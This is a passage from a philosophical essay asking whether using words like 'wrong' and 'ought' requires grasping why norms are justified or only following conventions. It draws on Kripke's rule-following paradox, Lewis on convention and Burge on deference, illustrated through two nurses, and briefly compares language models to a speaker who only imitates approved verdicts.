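# Whether using words like "wrong" and "ought" requires grasping why norms are justified or only following conventions

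## Two speakers who agree on what is wrong

Normative terms are words such as "wrong", "ought", "unfair" and "justified", which people use to apply standards to what someone does, believes or feels. Most people learn them young, from praise and blame, and use them without any theory of what makes a standard worth keeping. Philosophers disagree about how much a speaker has to understand to mean by these words what other people mean. Some require only that the speaker follow the community's conventions for applying them. Others think the meaning depends on how the speaker tends to apply the words and what conclusions the speaker tends to draw from them. Still others think a speaker could do all of this by imitation, and that a person who really thinks something wrong must have some understanding of why anyone should follow the norm against it.

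Suppose two nurses, Ruth and Colin, join the same hospital ward. After a month, both say that it is wrong to enter a patient's room with unwashed hands and wrong to wear the staff badge on the right. Both follow these rules, tell off students who break them and apologise when they slip. Ruth understands that washing protects patients from infection, and that wearing the badge on the left only marks who belongs to the ward, which any other position would do as well. Colin knows only what his colleagues approve of and condemn. If asked why either is wrong, he says that people here don't do it.

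On an ordinary shift, Ruth and Colin give the same verdicts. When Colin says "wrong" about the hands, does he think the same thing Ruth does?

Nicholas Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* offers one way to describe the difference between Ruth and Colin. Southwood doubts that a principle's form or content can distinguish a moral judgment from a conventional one, and looks instead at the role social practices play in grounding the judgment. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, the speaker takes a conventional judgment to rest directly on some social practice, and a moral judgment to do so at most derivatively. Psychologists test for a similar difference by asking whether an act would still be wrong if the authority allowed it. By Southwood's criterion, Ruth makes a moral judgment about hands and a conventional one about badges, while Colin makes two conventional judgments,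 though his sentences match hers word for word. The criterion doesn't settle whether Colin lacks a concept that Ruth has or has the same concept and applies it on poor grounds.

### The vocabulary

A norm is a standard by which conduct, belief or feeling counts as right or wrong, permitted or forbidden, such as the ward's rule about hands. *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2021) uses "normative" to cover everything from moral talk to thought about mafia norms. "Wrong" is a normative term because Ruth uses it to apply a norm, whereas "unwashed" only describes the hands.

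A convention is a regularity that people follow because others follow it and expect them to. David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of convention in 1969. The staff follow a convention when they wear their badges on the left. Hand-washing is just as regular on the ward, but Ruth would still have her reason to wash if every colleague stopped.

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Colin would object if he saw a badge on the right, and he has that disposition even on days when every badge is in its place.

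Concept possession is the ability to think the thought that a word expresses. A visitor can read "tachycardia" aloud from a chart without having the concept, while a nurse who thinks that the patient's heart is beating too fast has it even if she can't recall the word. What this ability is depends on what a concept is, and *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023) describes the main views. Many cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, word-like items that make up thoughts. Others take them to be abilities, so that the concept of a cat might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. A third view is that concepts are abstract meanings, which a thinker somehow "grasps".

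On the abilities view, Colin can do part of what the concept of wrongness requires, since he sorts acts as well as Ruth does. Whether he has the concept depends on which inferences count as the "certain inferences" it also requires. If he only needs to infer "don't do it" from "that's wrong", he has the concept. If he must also infer "there is something to be said against it, whatever people here think", he may not.

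### Word, thought and acceptance

It is easy to confuse three questions about Colin: what "wrong" means in English, what concept he has when he uses the word, and whether he accepts the norm he is citing.

Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, holds that a word's meaning is the concept it expresses, but he also stresses that people make mistakes. Someone can make mistakes in arithmetic and still mean addition by the plus sign. In the same way, the English word "wrong" keeps its public meaning however little Colin understands, and he can use it to say something true.

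Whether Colin shares Ruth's concept is a separate question. McPherson and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, treat concepts as components of thought that words express, and one word can express more than one concept, as "bank" does. They identify a concept by something like its role in inference, and they count a person's inferential dispositions as significant but defeasible evidence of which concept he has. Suppose that if Colin learned his colleagues had stopped washing their hands, he would conclude that unwashed hands were no longer wrong, while Ruth would not draw that conclusion. That is some evidence that they use "wrong" to express different concepts, though Colin might share Ruth's concept and hold a silly belief about what makes things wrong.

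Christopher Peacocke, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, holds that two concepts are distinct if substituting one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Colin learns nothing from "what my colleagues condemn is what my colleagues condemn." If he could learn something from "what my colleagues condemn is wrong," or could doubt it, then he has a concept of wrongness besides his concept of local disapproval. If he cannot see any difference between the two sentences, he has one concept with two labels.

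The classic account of acceptance comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, reads Hart as saying that a person accepts a rule when he intends to conform to it, criticises those who don't, doesn't fault others for criticising them, and expresses his criticism with words like "ought" and "wrong". A man who accepts that men should bare their heads in church will say it was wrong of him to keep his hat on last Sunday. He need not believe the rule is morally legitimate. Hart allows that the man's allegiance may come from self-interest, from unreflecting tradition or from "the mere wish to do as others do". So Colin accepts both ward rules as fully as Ruth does.

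A person can also understand a rule without accepting it. A colleague might be able to lecture on infection but wash her hands only when the supervisor is watching. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar figure, the "bad man" who cares about the law only because of its penalties. Her case and Colin's together show that we can't tell whether someone grasps a norm's justification from whether they accept the norm.

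Some theories do tie acceptance to the normative thought itself. Gibbard first explained a normative assertion as expressing acceptance of a system of norms, and later as expressing something like a plan. Colin plans to wash his hands and to object when others don't, so on such a theory he seems to have a full normative belief even before we ask about his reasons.

### What "grasping the justification" could mean

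A norm's justification is the set of reasons why people should follow it, as opposed to the fact that they do. Grasping it might mean knowing the correct justification, or being able to offer some justification, right or wrong. It might also mean only treating the norm as something people could justify or criticise.

Having the concept of wrongness does not require knowing the correct justification for a norm. A nurse who believed that washing removed foul vapours that caused fever would be mistaken about the medicine, but would still think it wrong to go in unwashed. Ruth has the medicine right, but her answer does not explain why patients should be protected. Utilitarians hold that happiness is the single moral aim, while others begin from duties or virtues. Baker, in *The Varieties of Normativity*, leaves it to moral theory to work out what is fundamental. These moral theories conflict,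 so if only those who know the correct one have the concept of wrongness, most moral philosophers lack it and cannot be disagreeing with one another about what is wrong.

Ordinary adults would do no better. McPherson and Plunkett (2020) describe how decently raised children internalise a "torrent of context-relevant guidance" about which acts and arrangements are fair, and they suggest that the capacities this training builds may be largely implicit. An account of concept possession that excluded people raised this way would exclude nearly everyone who uses the word "unfair".

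The demand that a speaker be able to offer some justification is more reasonable. Colin seems not to meet it for the hands, but the badge is a harder case. Dorsey (2025), in *Doing What's Done*, asks why he should hold his applause until the end of a piece by the classical pianist Glenn Gould when he may whoop after a solo by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins. He answers that the noise is rude in one setting and polite in the other, and that this reason need not depend on morality to count: "We do what's done because that's what's done." If Dorsey is right, "people here don't do it" is a good justification for the badge rule, and Colin's mistake is to give the same answer about hands.

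Requiring speakers to state their reasons also raises a problem. An experienced nurse may drop a pointless rule at once and keep to a useful one under pressure, yet have no answer when a student asks her why. Colin, meanwhile, could meet the requirement by memorizing the poster above the sink and reciting it. Anyone who defends the requirement needs to explain what makes a reason the speaker's own, and whether conduct can show a grasp that speech does not.

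The weakest requirement is that the speaker treat the norm as open to justification or criticism. Colin meets it if he considers "But is it a good rule?" a fair question, even if he cannot answer it. He fails if the question seems pointless to him, as it would to a chess player asked mid-game whether it is right that bishops move diagonally. The serious dispute is therefore whether people can think that something is wrong if they can give no reason at all for the norm, or if it never occurs to them that a norm might need one.

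### Rules of chess and rules with authority

A player who moves a bishop straight up the board breaks a rule, and so does a nurse who walks past the sink without washing their hands, but the two rules do not seem to bind in the same way. Baker uses "merely formal" for the kind of normativity found in any standard that one can meet or fall short of. His examples include chess, club rules, ancient honour codes, the law and the standards of beauty at the Miss America pageant. A person can ignore any of these without thereby making a mistake, but arguably cannot do the same with the requirements of morality, prudence or reason, which philosophers call authoritative. Baker's shortest description is that authoritative norms "really tell you what to do", though he concedes that such descriptions evoke the contrast without defining it.

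To show how little a merely formal norm requires, McPherson (2016), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, makes up the norm that you must touch your nose while playing any chess move. It is clear what would violate this norm, and a player who hears of it can say without confusion that he doesn't care.

The fact that a norm applies to people whether they care or not is not enough to make it authoritative. Philippa Foot pointed out, as both Baker and McPherson note, that rude behaviour is no less rude in someone indifferent to etiquette. A norm's structure is not enough either. Norms may forbid and permit, weigh considerations against each other, set ends or pick out virtues, and Baker finds these structures in games, pageants and manners as well as in morality. Colin may therefore have mastered the whole logic of "wrong", so that he never calls an act both wrong and permitted and always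 counts it wrong to omit what the rules require. A chess player has the same mastery of "illegal" and needs no opinion on whether chess is worth playing. Colin's mastery cannot show that he sees any more authority in the rule about hands than in the rule about badges.

For "illegal" and "impolite" that may not matter. Baker suggests that such terms assert a relation between an act and a system of rules, and a speaker who knows the system would seem to know enough. "Wrong" and especially "ought" are harder. McPherson describes someone who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, that the prudent thing is to take the money and run, and who then asks what she ought to do. She has already answered the moral and prudential questions, so her "ought", which McPherson calls the practical ought, must express something further.

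Suppose a patient on the ward is choking, and the nearest sink is at the far end of the corridor, so washing hands first would delay help. Ruth can ask what she ought to do, all things considered, while Colin can ask which breach his colleagues would forgive. The dispute over Colin's concepts is largely about whether he can also ask Ruth's question.

Some philosophers deny that there is any such further question. McPherson states their case, which is that morality is morally authoritative, prudence is prudentially authoritative, and there is no other coherent notion of authority. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, also acknowledge that some philosophers reject authoritative facts and that others cannot make sense of the idea. If the sceptics are right, Ruth merely knows one more system of norms than Colin does, and he could learn it in a few afternoons.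 McPherson replies that the woman with the money would then have no interesting question to ask, even though she might well agonise over it. This reply has some force, but people can also agonise over confused questions.

Merely formal norms still matter. Woods (2018) points out in *The Authority of Formality* that people collectively treat etiquette, legality and honour as important for assessing one another and as grounds for sanctions. For example, a nurse who wears her badge on the right will be reprimanded.

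### Why people ask this about language models

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict and produce text, and its developer usually trains it further to act as an assistant. A specification is the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's specification a "formal framework for model behavior", and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and style among the things it covers. A model that has learned from people's writing what they condemn, and from its developer which standards to state, looks a good deal like Colin. The philosopher Joshua May, who wrote a paper in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which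 is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). May does not believe that current systems have this competence, and he says that researchers lack tests that could show it. The term "moral competence" has no settled definition. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and Colin, who behaves well, might well meet that description.

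## The rule-following problem: what makes a use of a word correct

Ruth and Colin each learned "wrong" from a limited number of examples, and they now apply it to acts that nobody mentioned when they were learning. Some of these uses are correct and others are mistaken. In sections 185 to 242 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what makes the use of any word correct or mistaken. The answer partly determines whether a speaker can rely on convention or dispositions, or needs to grasp reasons.

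Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who has practised number series with a pupil, using only numbers below 1000. She asks him to keep adding 2 beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When she objects, he says he is going on in the same way. He may have understood her order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Her examples fit his rule as well as hers. She can insist that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but she wasn't thinking of that step when she gave the order, so it is unclear what made it the step she meant.

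In section 201 Wittgenstein turns the difficulty into a paradox. If people can interpret a rule so that any action accords with it, they can also interpret it so that any action conflicts with it, and then it makes no sense to speak of accord or conflict.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made this paradox famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented the argument as it had struck him and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, endorsed neither the sceptical argument nor the solution he found in Wittgenstein.

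Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, and Kripke picks a low one for convenience. Jones now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have said 5, if he is using "plus" as he used it before, because he has always meant a different function by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition of this function, quus:

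x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit both functions, since plus and quus give the same results when both numbers are below 57. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and asks only what makes it true that Jones meant plus.

Jones may cite any fact in reply, and the sceptic grants him a perfect memory and complete knowledge of his past behaviour and mental life. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, concludes that the problem is not about how people know what they mean. If Jones has all the facts and still cannot find the one that made his word mean plus, there seems to be no such fact. The same reasoning would then apply to what he means today. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. Kripke adds that this fact must also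 show why Jones is justified in answering 125 and is not just guessing.

### A deviant rule for "wrong"

Suppose that Ruth and Colin have never had to judge an act that affected anyone over the age of 100. Call an act "quong" if it is wrong and affects nobody over 100. Every act they have called wrong so far was also quong, and no act they have called permissible was. Then a patient of 103 arrives on the ward, and a student walks into her room with unwashed hands. Ruth and Colin both say that this is wrong. The sceptic replies that they should not have called it wrong, because by "wrong" they had always meant quong. He is asking what made their word stand for one standard and not the other.

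The rule-following problem remains if "wrong" expresses a plan, as Gibbard holds, rather than describing a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" He might be expressing a plan to write a fugue, or a plan to write a fugue before a certain date and a novel after it. Similarly, Colin's plan to object to unwashed hands might be a plan to object unless the patient is over 100.

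Most people will feel that quong is too contrived for anyone to have meant it. David Lewis built a theory on this reaction in 1983. He thought that when several properties fit a speaker's use equally well, the word refers to the most natural one, whose instances are most genuinely alike. Adding is always the same kind of thing, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian later objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Wright also pointed out that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses for simplicity.

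Even if Lewis is right about quong, the ward has other rival rules that are not contrived. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, observes that whatever a person does conforms to infinitely many rules, because it conforms to "do this if C" for any condition C that is true. Each time Colin called unwashed hands wrong, he conformed to "say 'wrong' if your colleagues would condemn it" and also to "say 'wrong' if it puts a patient at risk". Both conditions are natural, and on this ward they have always occurred together. If the staff gave up washing, unwashed hands would still put patients at risk, but Colin's colleagues would no longer condemn them.

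### Why stating a reason does not settle the next case

Jones will probably protest that he learned a method and never worked from examples alone. He was taught to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic answers that by "count" Jones meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the original heaps held 57 or more.

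Ruth is in the same position when she explains that going in unwashed is wrong because it exposes the patient to harm. She learned "harm" from examples too, and none of them involved anyone over 100, so she may have meant something that only people of 100 or younger can suffer. If she adds that she meant harm to anybody, whatever their age, the sceptic will ask what she meant by "anybody". She can keep offering explanations in words that he can reinterpret, or she can stop at one and insist that nobody could misapply it. But if she stops, she has to say what makes that explanation different from the others, which is what the sceptic wanted to know in the first place.

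A related regress starts from the idea that following a rule means drawing an inference. Ruth might reason, "It is wrong to visit a patient with unwashed hands, this student's hands are unwashed, so this is wrong." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Crispin Wright objected that she has to apply the concept "unwashed" before she can use the second premise. If applying that concept takes another inference, it will need another premise, and so on. Wright concluded that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us. Boghossian argued similarly that drawing the conclusion from the premises is itself following a rule, so if following a rule always required an inference, nobody could ever draw one.

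These regresses refute a crude version of the view that Ruth needs to grasp a justification. In this version, she keeps a stated reason in mind and derives each verdict from it alone. But a list of reasons, like a list of examples, cannot by itself determine how it applies to new cases.

They don't refute every version, because people may be able to understand a reason without interpreting it. Wittgenstein says in section 201 that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it. John McDowell thinks this resolves the paradox. He thinks the mistake was to assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can sort one case from another. After years of nursing, Ruth may simply see that a woman of 103 can catch an infection like anyone else.

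Kripke considers the idea that meaning something is a basic mental state, one that can't be explained in other terms, and calls it "desperate". He finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover an unlimited number of cases. Boghossian and others reply that Kripke has given no good argument against such basic facts. They seem to be right that he hasn't refuted the idea, but the idea does little to help someone who wants to know whether Colin is in the same state as Ruth.

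### Dispositions

Another reply is that what Jones means depends on how he would answer, including to addition problems he has not yet seen. On the simplest version of this view, he means plus if he is disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke raised three objections.

The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before he finished reading them, so he has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers like these, and then everything Jones is disposed to say fits both.

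Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are similarly unlimited. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. For sums too long for Jones, the right answer is the one he would reach by repeating, as often as necessary, steps he is already disposed to take, such as adding two digits and carrying one. A few simple dispositions would then together cover every sum. But describing Jones as repeating a procedure seems to presuppose that he is already following one rule and not another.

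Kripke also objected that nobody knows what Jones would say if his brain were given enough extra matter to handle enormous numbers, since he might go mad. In 1989 Boghossian was unconvinced, because physicists can know how the volume of an ideal gas would vary with pressure without knowing everything else that would be true of such a gas. He admitted that some idealisations are unfair. For example, a tortoise can't outrun a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and faster. But he thought it was up to Kripke to show that the idealisation of Jones was unfair. By 2015 Boghossian was arguing that it was unfair, because with a brain the size of the universe Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody concludes that Jones has the potential to be world champion.

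Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to "19 + 19". If her dispositions fix what she means, she has correctly computed some other function. Boghossian's example is a man who calls horses "horse" but is also disposed to say it when he sees a horsey-looking cow on a dark night. The simple theory implies that his word means "horse or cow", and that he has made no mistake. Likewise, if Colin tends to excuse his friends for things he condemns in others, the theory implies that his word "wrong" doesn't apply to those things when his friends do them.

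The usual remedy is to count only the dispositions that people show under good conditions. According to Boghossian, the theorist must then find a property shared by all and only the dispositions to use a word correctly, and describe it without mentioning meaning. She must also show that these dispositions amount to a standard that speakers would be motivated to meet.

Jared Warren attempted this in 2020. He counts only the answers Jones gives when Jones is clear-headed, meaning not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Jones means plus if, under these conditions, he almost always gives the sum and his share of other answers shrinks towards zero as he does more problems. One objection, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a clear-headed Jones might mean some other function and keep getting it wrong by giving the sum. To rule this out, Warren would have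 to add that Jones means plus, which is what he set out to explain. Warren could fairly answer that no such person is possible on his theory, because meaning plus is just having this disposition.

"Wrong" is a harder case for Warren than addition is. Clear-headed people nearly always agree on sums, but many sober, well-rested slaveholders judged that slavery was permissible, and Warren's conditions do not exclude them. A dispositionalist must either find better conditions that do not build in the right moral answers or accept that slaveholders meant something else by "wrong".

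Other recent defenders change what a person must be disposed to do. In *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Båve describes the general view as holding that to have a concept is to be disposed to do something, such as infer in a certain way. His own version uses counterfactual conditionals, which are statements about what a person would do if circumstances were different. On such an account, the relevant fact about Colin may be what he would conclude if his colleagues stopped washing, rather than which acts he calls wrong today.

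Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each word to a single disposition, and that all of a speaker's dispositions taken together could fix what he means. Colin may be disposed to excuse a friend, but also to take the excuse back when someone points out that he was harder on a stranger. A theorist who counts both dispositions has some basis for calling the excuse a mistake.

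### Whether meaning is normative

Kripke thought nearly all his other objections reduced to the third. A theorist who described Jones's dispositions perfectly would have described only what he will say. But if Jones meant plus, he *should* say 125, whether or not he will.

In 1989 Boghossian explained this normativity as the familiar fact that words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and nothing else. Few philosophers deny this, but they dispute whether it puts speakers under any obligation. Daniel Whiting thinks the meaning of a word makes it permissible to apply the word correctly and obligatory not to apply it incorrectly, unless something more important outweighs this. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss disagree, as Boghossian later did.

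The critics have a good case. Suppose a woman tells a car thief that her green car is blue. Her statement is false, because "blue" means blue. It doesn't follow that she ought to have said "green", or that she has broken a duty that comes with the word. Whether she ought to speak truly depends on her aims and on morality. If so, a theory of dispositions only needs to get the conditions of correct use right, and Kripke's third objection adds nothing to his second.

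This debate applies to "green" and "plus" as much as to "wrong". When Ruth tells the student that what he did was wrong, she is applying a norm to him, and whether she has used the word correctly is a separate question. Philosophers can therefore deny that meaning is normative and still count "wrong" as a normative term. They can also disagree about meaning without disagreeing about whether Colin sees any authority in the rule about hands.

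### Agreement with other speakers

In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, Kripke concedes that no fact about Jones makes his word mean plus. He asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means plus", and what they gain by saying it, rather than what would make it true. They say it when Jones's answers agree with their own often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. Saying it is useful because it marks Jones as someone whose counting they can rely on, for example when they buy five apples from him. If people considered Jones on his own, they could not distinguish what is right from what seems right to him, so they can speak of his mistakes only if there is a community whose answers he might fail to match. By this standard, Colin means the same by "wrong" as everyone else on the ward as long as his verdicts match theirs.

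Boghossian doubts that appealing to the community adds anything to the explanation. If Smith knows that he himself is drunk, he won't demand that Jones's sums agree with his. He will want them to agree with the answers he would give when adding reliably. But then Smith really cares whether Jones gives the correct sum, and Smith's own answers are irrelevant.

In a 1980 book, Wright had gone further than Kripke's solution by making the community's assent the standard of correctness. He accepted that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet."

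McDowell objected in 1984 that appealing to the community loses the difference between being right and agreeing with others. If there is nothing the whole community could get wrong, someone who departs from it is merely out of step, and calling her mistaken adds nothing. Philosophers turned to the community to save the distinction between being right and seeming right, but on Wright's view that distinction disappears again for the community as a whole. Wright (1984) in effect accepts this consequence. He holds that the community can support a thinner notion of correctness, but that it does no better at securing objective meaning than a speaker with a private language.

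Boghossian shows that the problem also arises for non-moral words. If one man can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, so can 17,000 people like him. If their agreement set the standard, "horse" would mean "horse or cow".

The problem with equating correct use with agreement is easier to see with moral words, because people often use them to criticise their own communities. Suppose that staff in every hospital think it fine to discuss patients' diagnoses in the lift, and a new nurse says that it is wrong. If correct use is just agreement, she has misused the word. If she wins everyone over, she will be right from then on, but her colleagues will have been right until then, whereas she meant that they were already mistaken. A defender of convention can reply that communities share ways of arguing as well as verdicts, and that the nurse is relying on those shared ways of arguing. This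 view is better, but it no longer equates being right with present agreement.

Wittgenstein may never have held the view that McDowell attacks, that a community's agreement makes a use of a word correct. In section 241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he denies that human agreement decides what is true or false. He says that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life", not in opinions. McDowell's own position is similar. He thinks people come to understand a rule through training in a shared practice, but their agreement doesn't make a particular use correct.

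### Three answers to the sceptic

If the sceptic asks again about the patient of 103, those who think convention is enough will answer that English speakers have a practice of using "wrong", and that Ruth and Colin mean what others mean because they take part in it. On this view, the student's act is wrong and not merely quong because the practice has no exception for the very old. Colin doesn't need an opinion about why anyone should wash. Critics of this answer will raise the case of the nurse in the lift.

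Dispositionalists look instead at what each speaker would say and infer under conditions that exclude error. They can allow that Ruth and Colin mean different things, even though the two have never disagreed, because Ruth and Colin would judge differently if the ward stopped washing. But dispositionalists have difficulty describing the right conditions without assuming which answers are correct.

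Those who require a grasp of justification hold that the new case belongs with the old ones because the same reason applies to it. An infection is dangerous to a woman of 103 too, so the reason for washing still holds. Ruth can see this for herself, while Colin may have to wait to find out what his colleagues say. But the sceptic can reinterpret any reason Ruth puts into words, so her grasp can't consist in having a formula. It may be a basic kind of understanding, as McDowell would say, or a well-trained set of dispositions. Other philosophers, including Hannah Ginsborg and Robert Brandom, look for a position in between. Ginsborg adds to the disposition the speaker's sense that her response is appropriate, and Brandom explains meaning by the commitments that speakers attribute to one another.

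## The case that convention is enough

People can think about many things they can't explain. A man may believe that his wedding ring is gold although he couldn't tell gold from a good imitation, and if the ring is brass, he has a false belief about gold. Philosophers who think convention is enough apply the same standard to "wrong". On their view, Colin shares Ruth's concept because he takes part in the practice that gives the word its meaning. He uses the word as other English speakers do and accepts correction when he misuses it. They hold that he can have the concept without knowing that nurses should wash their hands because of infection, just as the man can have the concept of gold without knowing metallurgy.

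### Lewis's conditions

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) begins with situations in which people want to coordinate and could do so in more than one way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to meet for dinner and don't mind whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. If they keep going to Luigi's because each expects to find the other there, they have a convention. More exactly, Lewis counts a regularity R in what a group does in a recurring situation as a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

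1. all the members of the group follow R;
2. each of them expects the rest to follow it;
3. they rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. each wants R to be universal, as long as no more than one person breaks it;
5. there is a rival regularity, R′, that each would want to be universal instead, as long as no more than one person broke that.

Nobody can follow R and R′ at once. The five conditions must also be common knowledge, which means everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis finally relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

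These conditions don't require anyone to have agreed to anything. Bertrand Russell pointed out that people who could not yet speak could hardly have met to decide what to call a cow.

On Ruth and Colin's ward, the staff call needles and blades "sharps". They all use the word, expect the others to use it, and want nobody to get pricked. Each wants everyone to say "sharps" as long as nearly everyone does, and would be just as happy with "points" if nearly everyone said that.

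"Wrong" also meets the conditions if R is the practice of using only that sound to condemn what people do. French speakers condemn things perfectly well with different sounds. But the conditions aren't met if R is the practice of calling unwashed hands wrong. The fifth condition would require Ruth to want everyone to call unwashed hands acceptable as long as nearly everyone else did. She wouldn't want that, because patients would catch more infections.

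Lewis's analysis therefore supports the claim that convention determines what English speakers mean by "wrong", but not the further claim that it determines which acts are wrong. W. V. Quine pressed a similar distinction against Rudolf Carnap, who had treated logic as true by convention. Convention explains why the sentence "Everything is identical to itself" means what it does, but Quine saw no reason to think it also makes the sentence true. Gilbert Harman does make the further claim about morality, since he thinks moral truths result from social conventions and hold only relative to them. Colin's defender doesn't need Harman's view, because Colin only needs to express the same thought as other speakers when he uses "wrong".

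Lewis also explained how a mere convention could give rise to an "ought". Once the staff all wear their badges on the left, Colin can see that the others expect and want him to do the same, and he wants to do so himself. Other things being equal, people ought to do what suits both their own preferences and everyone else's, so Colin ought to wear his badge on the left, and his colleagues will reproach him if he doesn't. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. A group of rational people could, in theory, keep a convention without ever treating it as a norm or reproaching anyone who broke it. Her reply is sound, but it does little to weaken the example. If Lewis is right about how conventions usually develop, someone can arrive at a sincere "ought" about badges by noticing what other people do and want.

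The demand for common knowledge is a bigger problem, because it seems to require speakers to understand their own practice rather well. In 1975 Tyler Burge described an isolated society with a single language, whose members believe on religious grounds that no other language is possible. They would reject Lewis's fifth condition, yet their words have their meanings by convention as much as anyone's do. Burge thought a convention is arbitrary because of people's situation, not because of what is in their minds. The practice arose by historical accident, and its members could have learned a different one with similar effort that served much the same purpose. Stotts, in *Conventions without knowledge of conformity*, goes further, arguing that people can share a convention without knowing that they and the others conform to it. Some of her examples are central conventions about meaning.

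If Burge and Stotts are right, Colin can follow the conventions for "wrong" without knowing that they are conventions, let alone what purpose they serve.

### Elms, beeches and arthritis

In Lewis's revised account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out for sentence meaning, a convention can be a regularity in what people believe as well as what they do, and other people's conformity can give someone a reason to believe something. For example, a nurse who hears a colleague shout "The oxygen is off!" has a reason to believe it is. Speakers also rely on one another to determine what their own words apply to, which philosophers call deference.

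The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. All he knew about either was that it is a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. To show that nothing in his mind explained this, he imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where he has an exact double and where people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. The double has the same thoughts and dispositions as Putnam, but when he says "elm" he is talking about beeches.

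Putnam explained the difference with a "division of linguistic labor". Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can test whether a piece of metal is gold. Everyone who cares about gold has to learn the word, but most can leave the testing to those few. He proposed that every linguistic community has some words like this.

Putnam's example concerns what words apply to. Burge (1979) argued in *Individualism and the mental* that other speakers also help determine what a person thinks. His argument has three steps. In the first, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else could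 be wrong with his thigh.

In the second step, Burge imagines that the patient lived exactly the same life, up to the moment when he spoke to the doctor, in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. He has the same pains, hears the same words and is inclined to say the same things. In the third step, Burge concludes that the patient in this other community has no beliefs about arthritis, since no one around him has a word for it and he could hardly have picked up the notion by himself. The patient's body and private experience are the same in both cases. Only other people's use of the word differs, yet he has a false belief about arthritis in the first case and no belief about it in the second.

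Jackman distinguishes the two examples in *Convention and Language*. Putnam's knowledge of elms is too limited to determine which trees he means, whereas the patient's beliefs about arthritis point to the wrong ailment. Greenberg (2007) writes in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that people can have thoughts involving a concept they have not mastered.

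Colin's critics therefore have to show that "wrong" is unlike "arthritis". They can't conclude that he lacks the concept of wrongness just because he understands it less well than Ruth does. The patient understands arthritis less well than his doctor does, yet he still has beliefs about arthritis, some of them false.

One difficulty with deference is that not every speaker can defer. Putnam cannot follow Lewis's convention by deciding to call elms "elms" as long as other people do, because he can't pick out elms before he has the word. He can only intend to use "elm" for whatever trees the others use it for, and this works because a botanist somewhere can recognise an elm. If every speaker relied on the others to identify the trees, the word would not apply to any tree in particular.

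### Experts on what is wrong

People clearly defer to others about moral words in some ways. They learn "unfair" from parents and teachers long before they can defend a view of fairness, and they ask for advice about hard cases. Suppose a dying man's family asks the hospital staff not to tell him his diagnosis. Colin, one of the staff, can't decide whether it would be wrong to agree. He asks the hospital chaplain, who says it would be, and he believes her.

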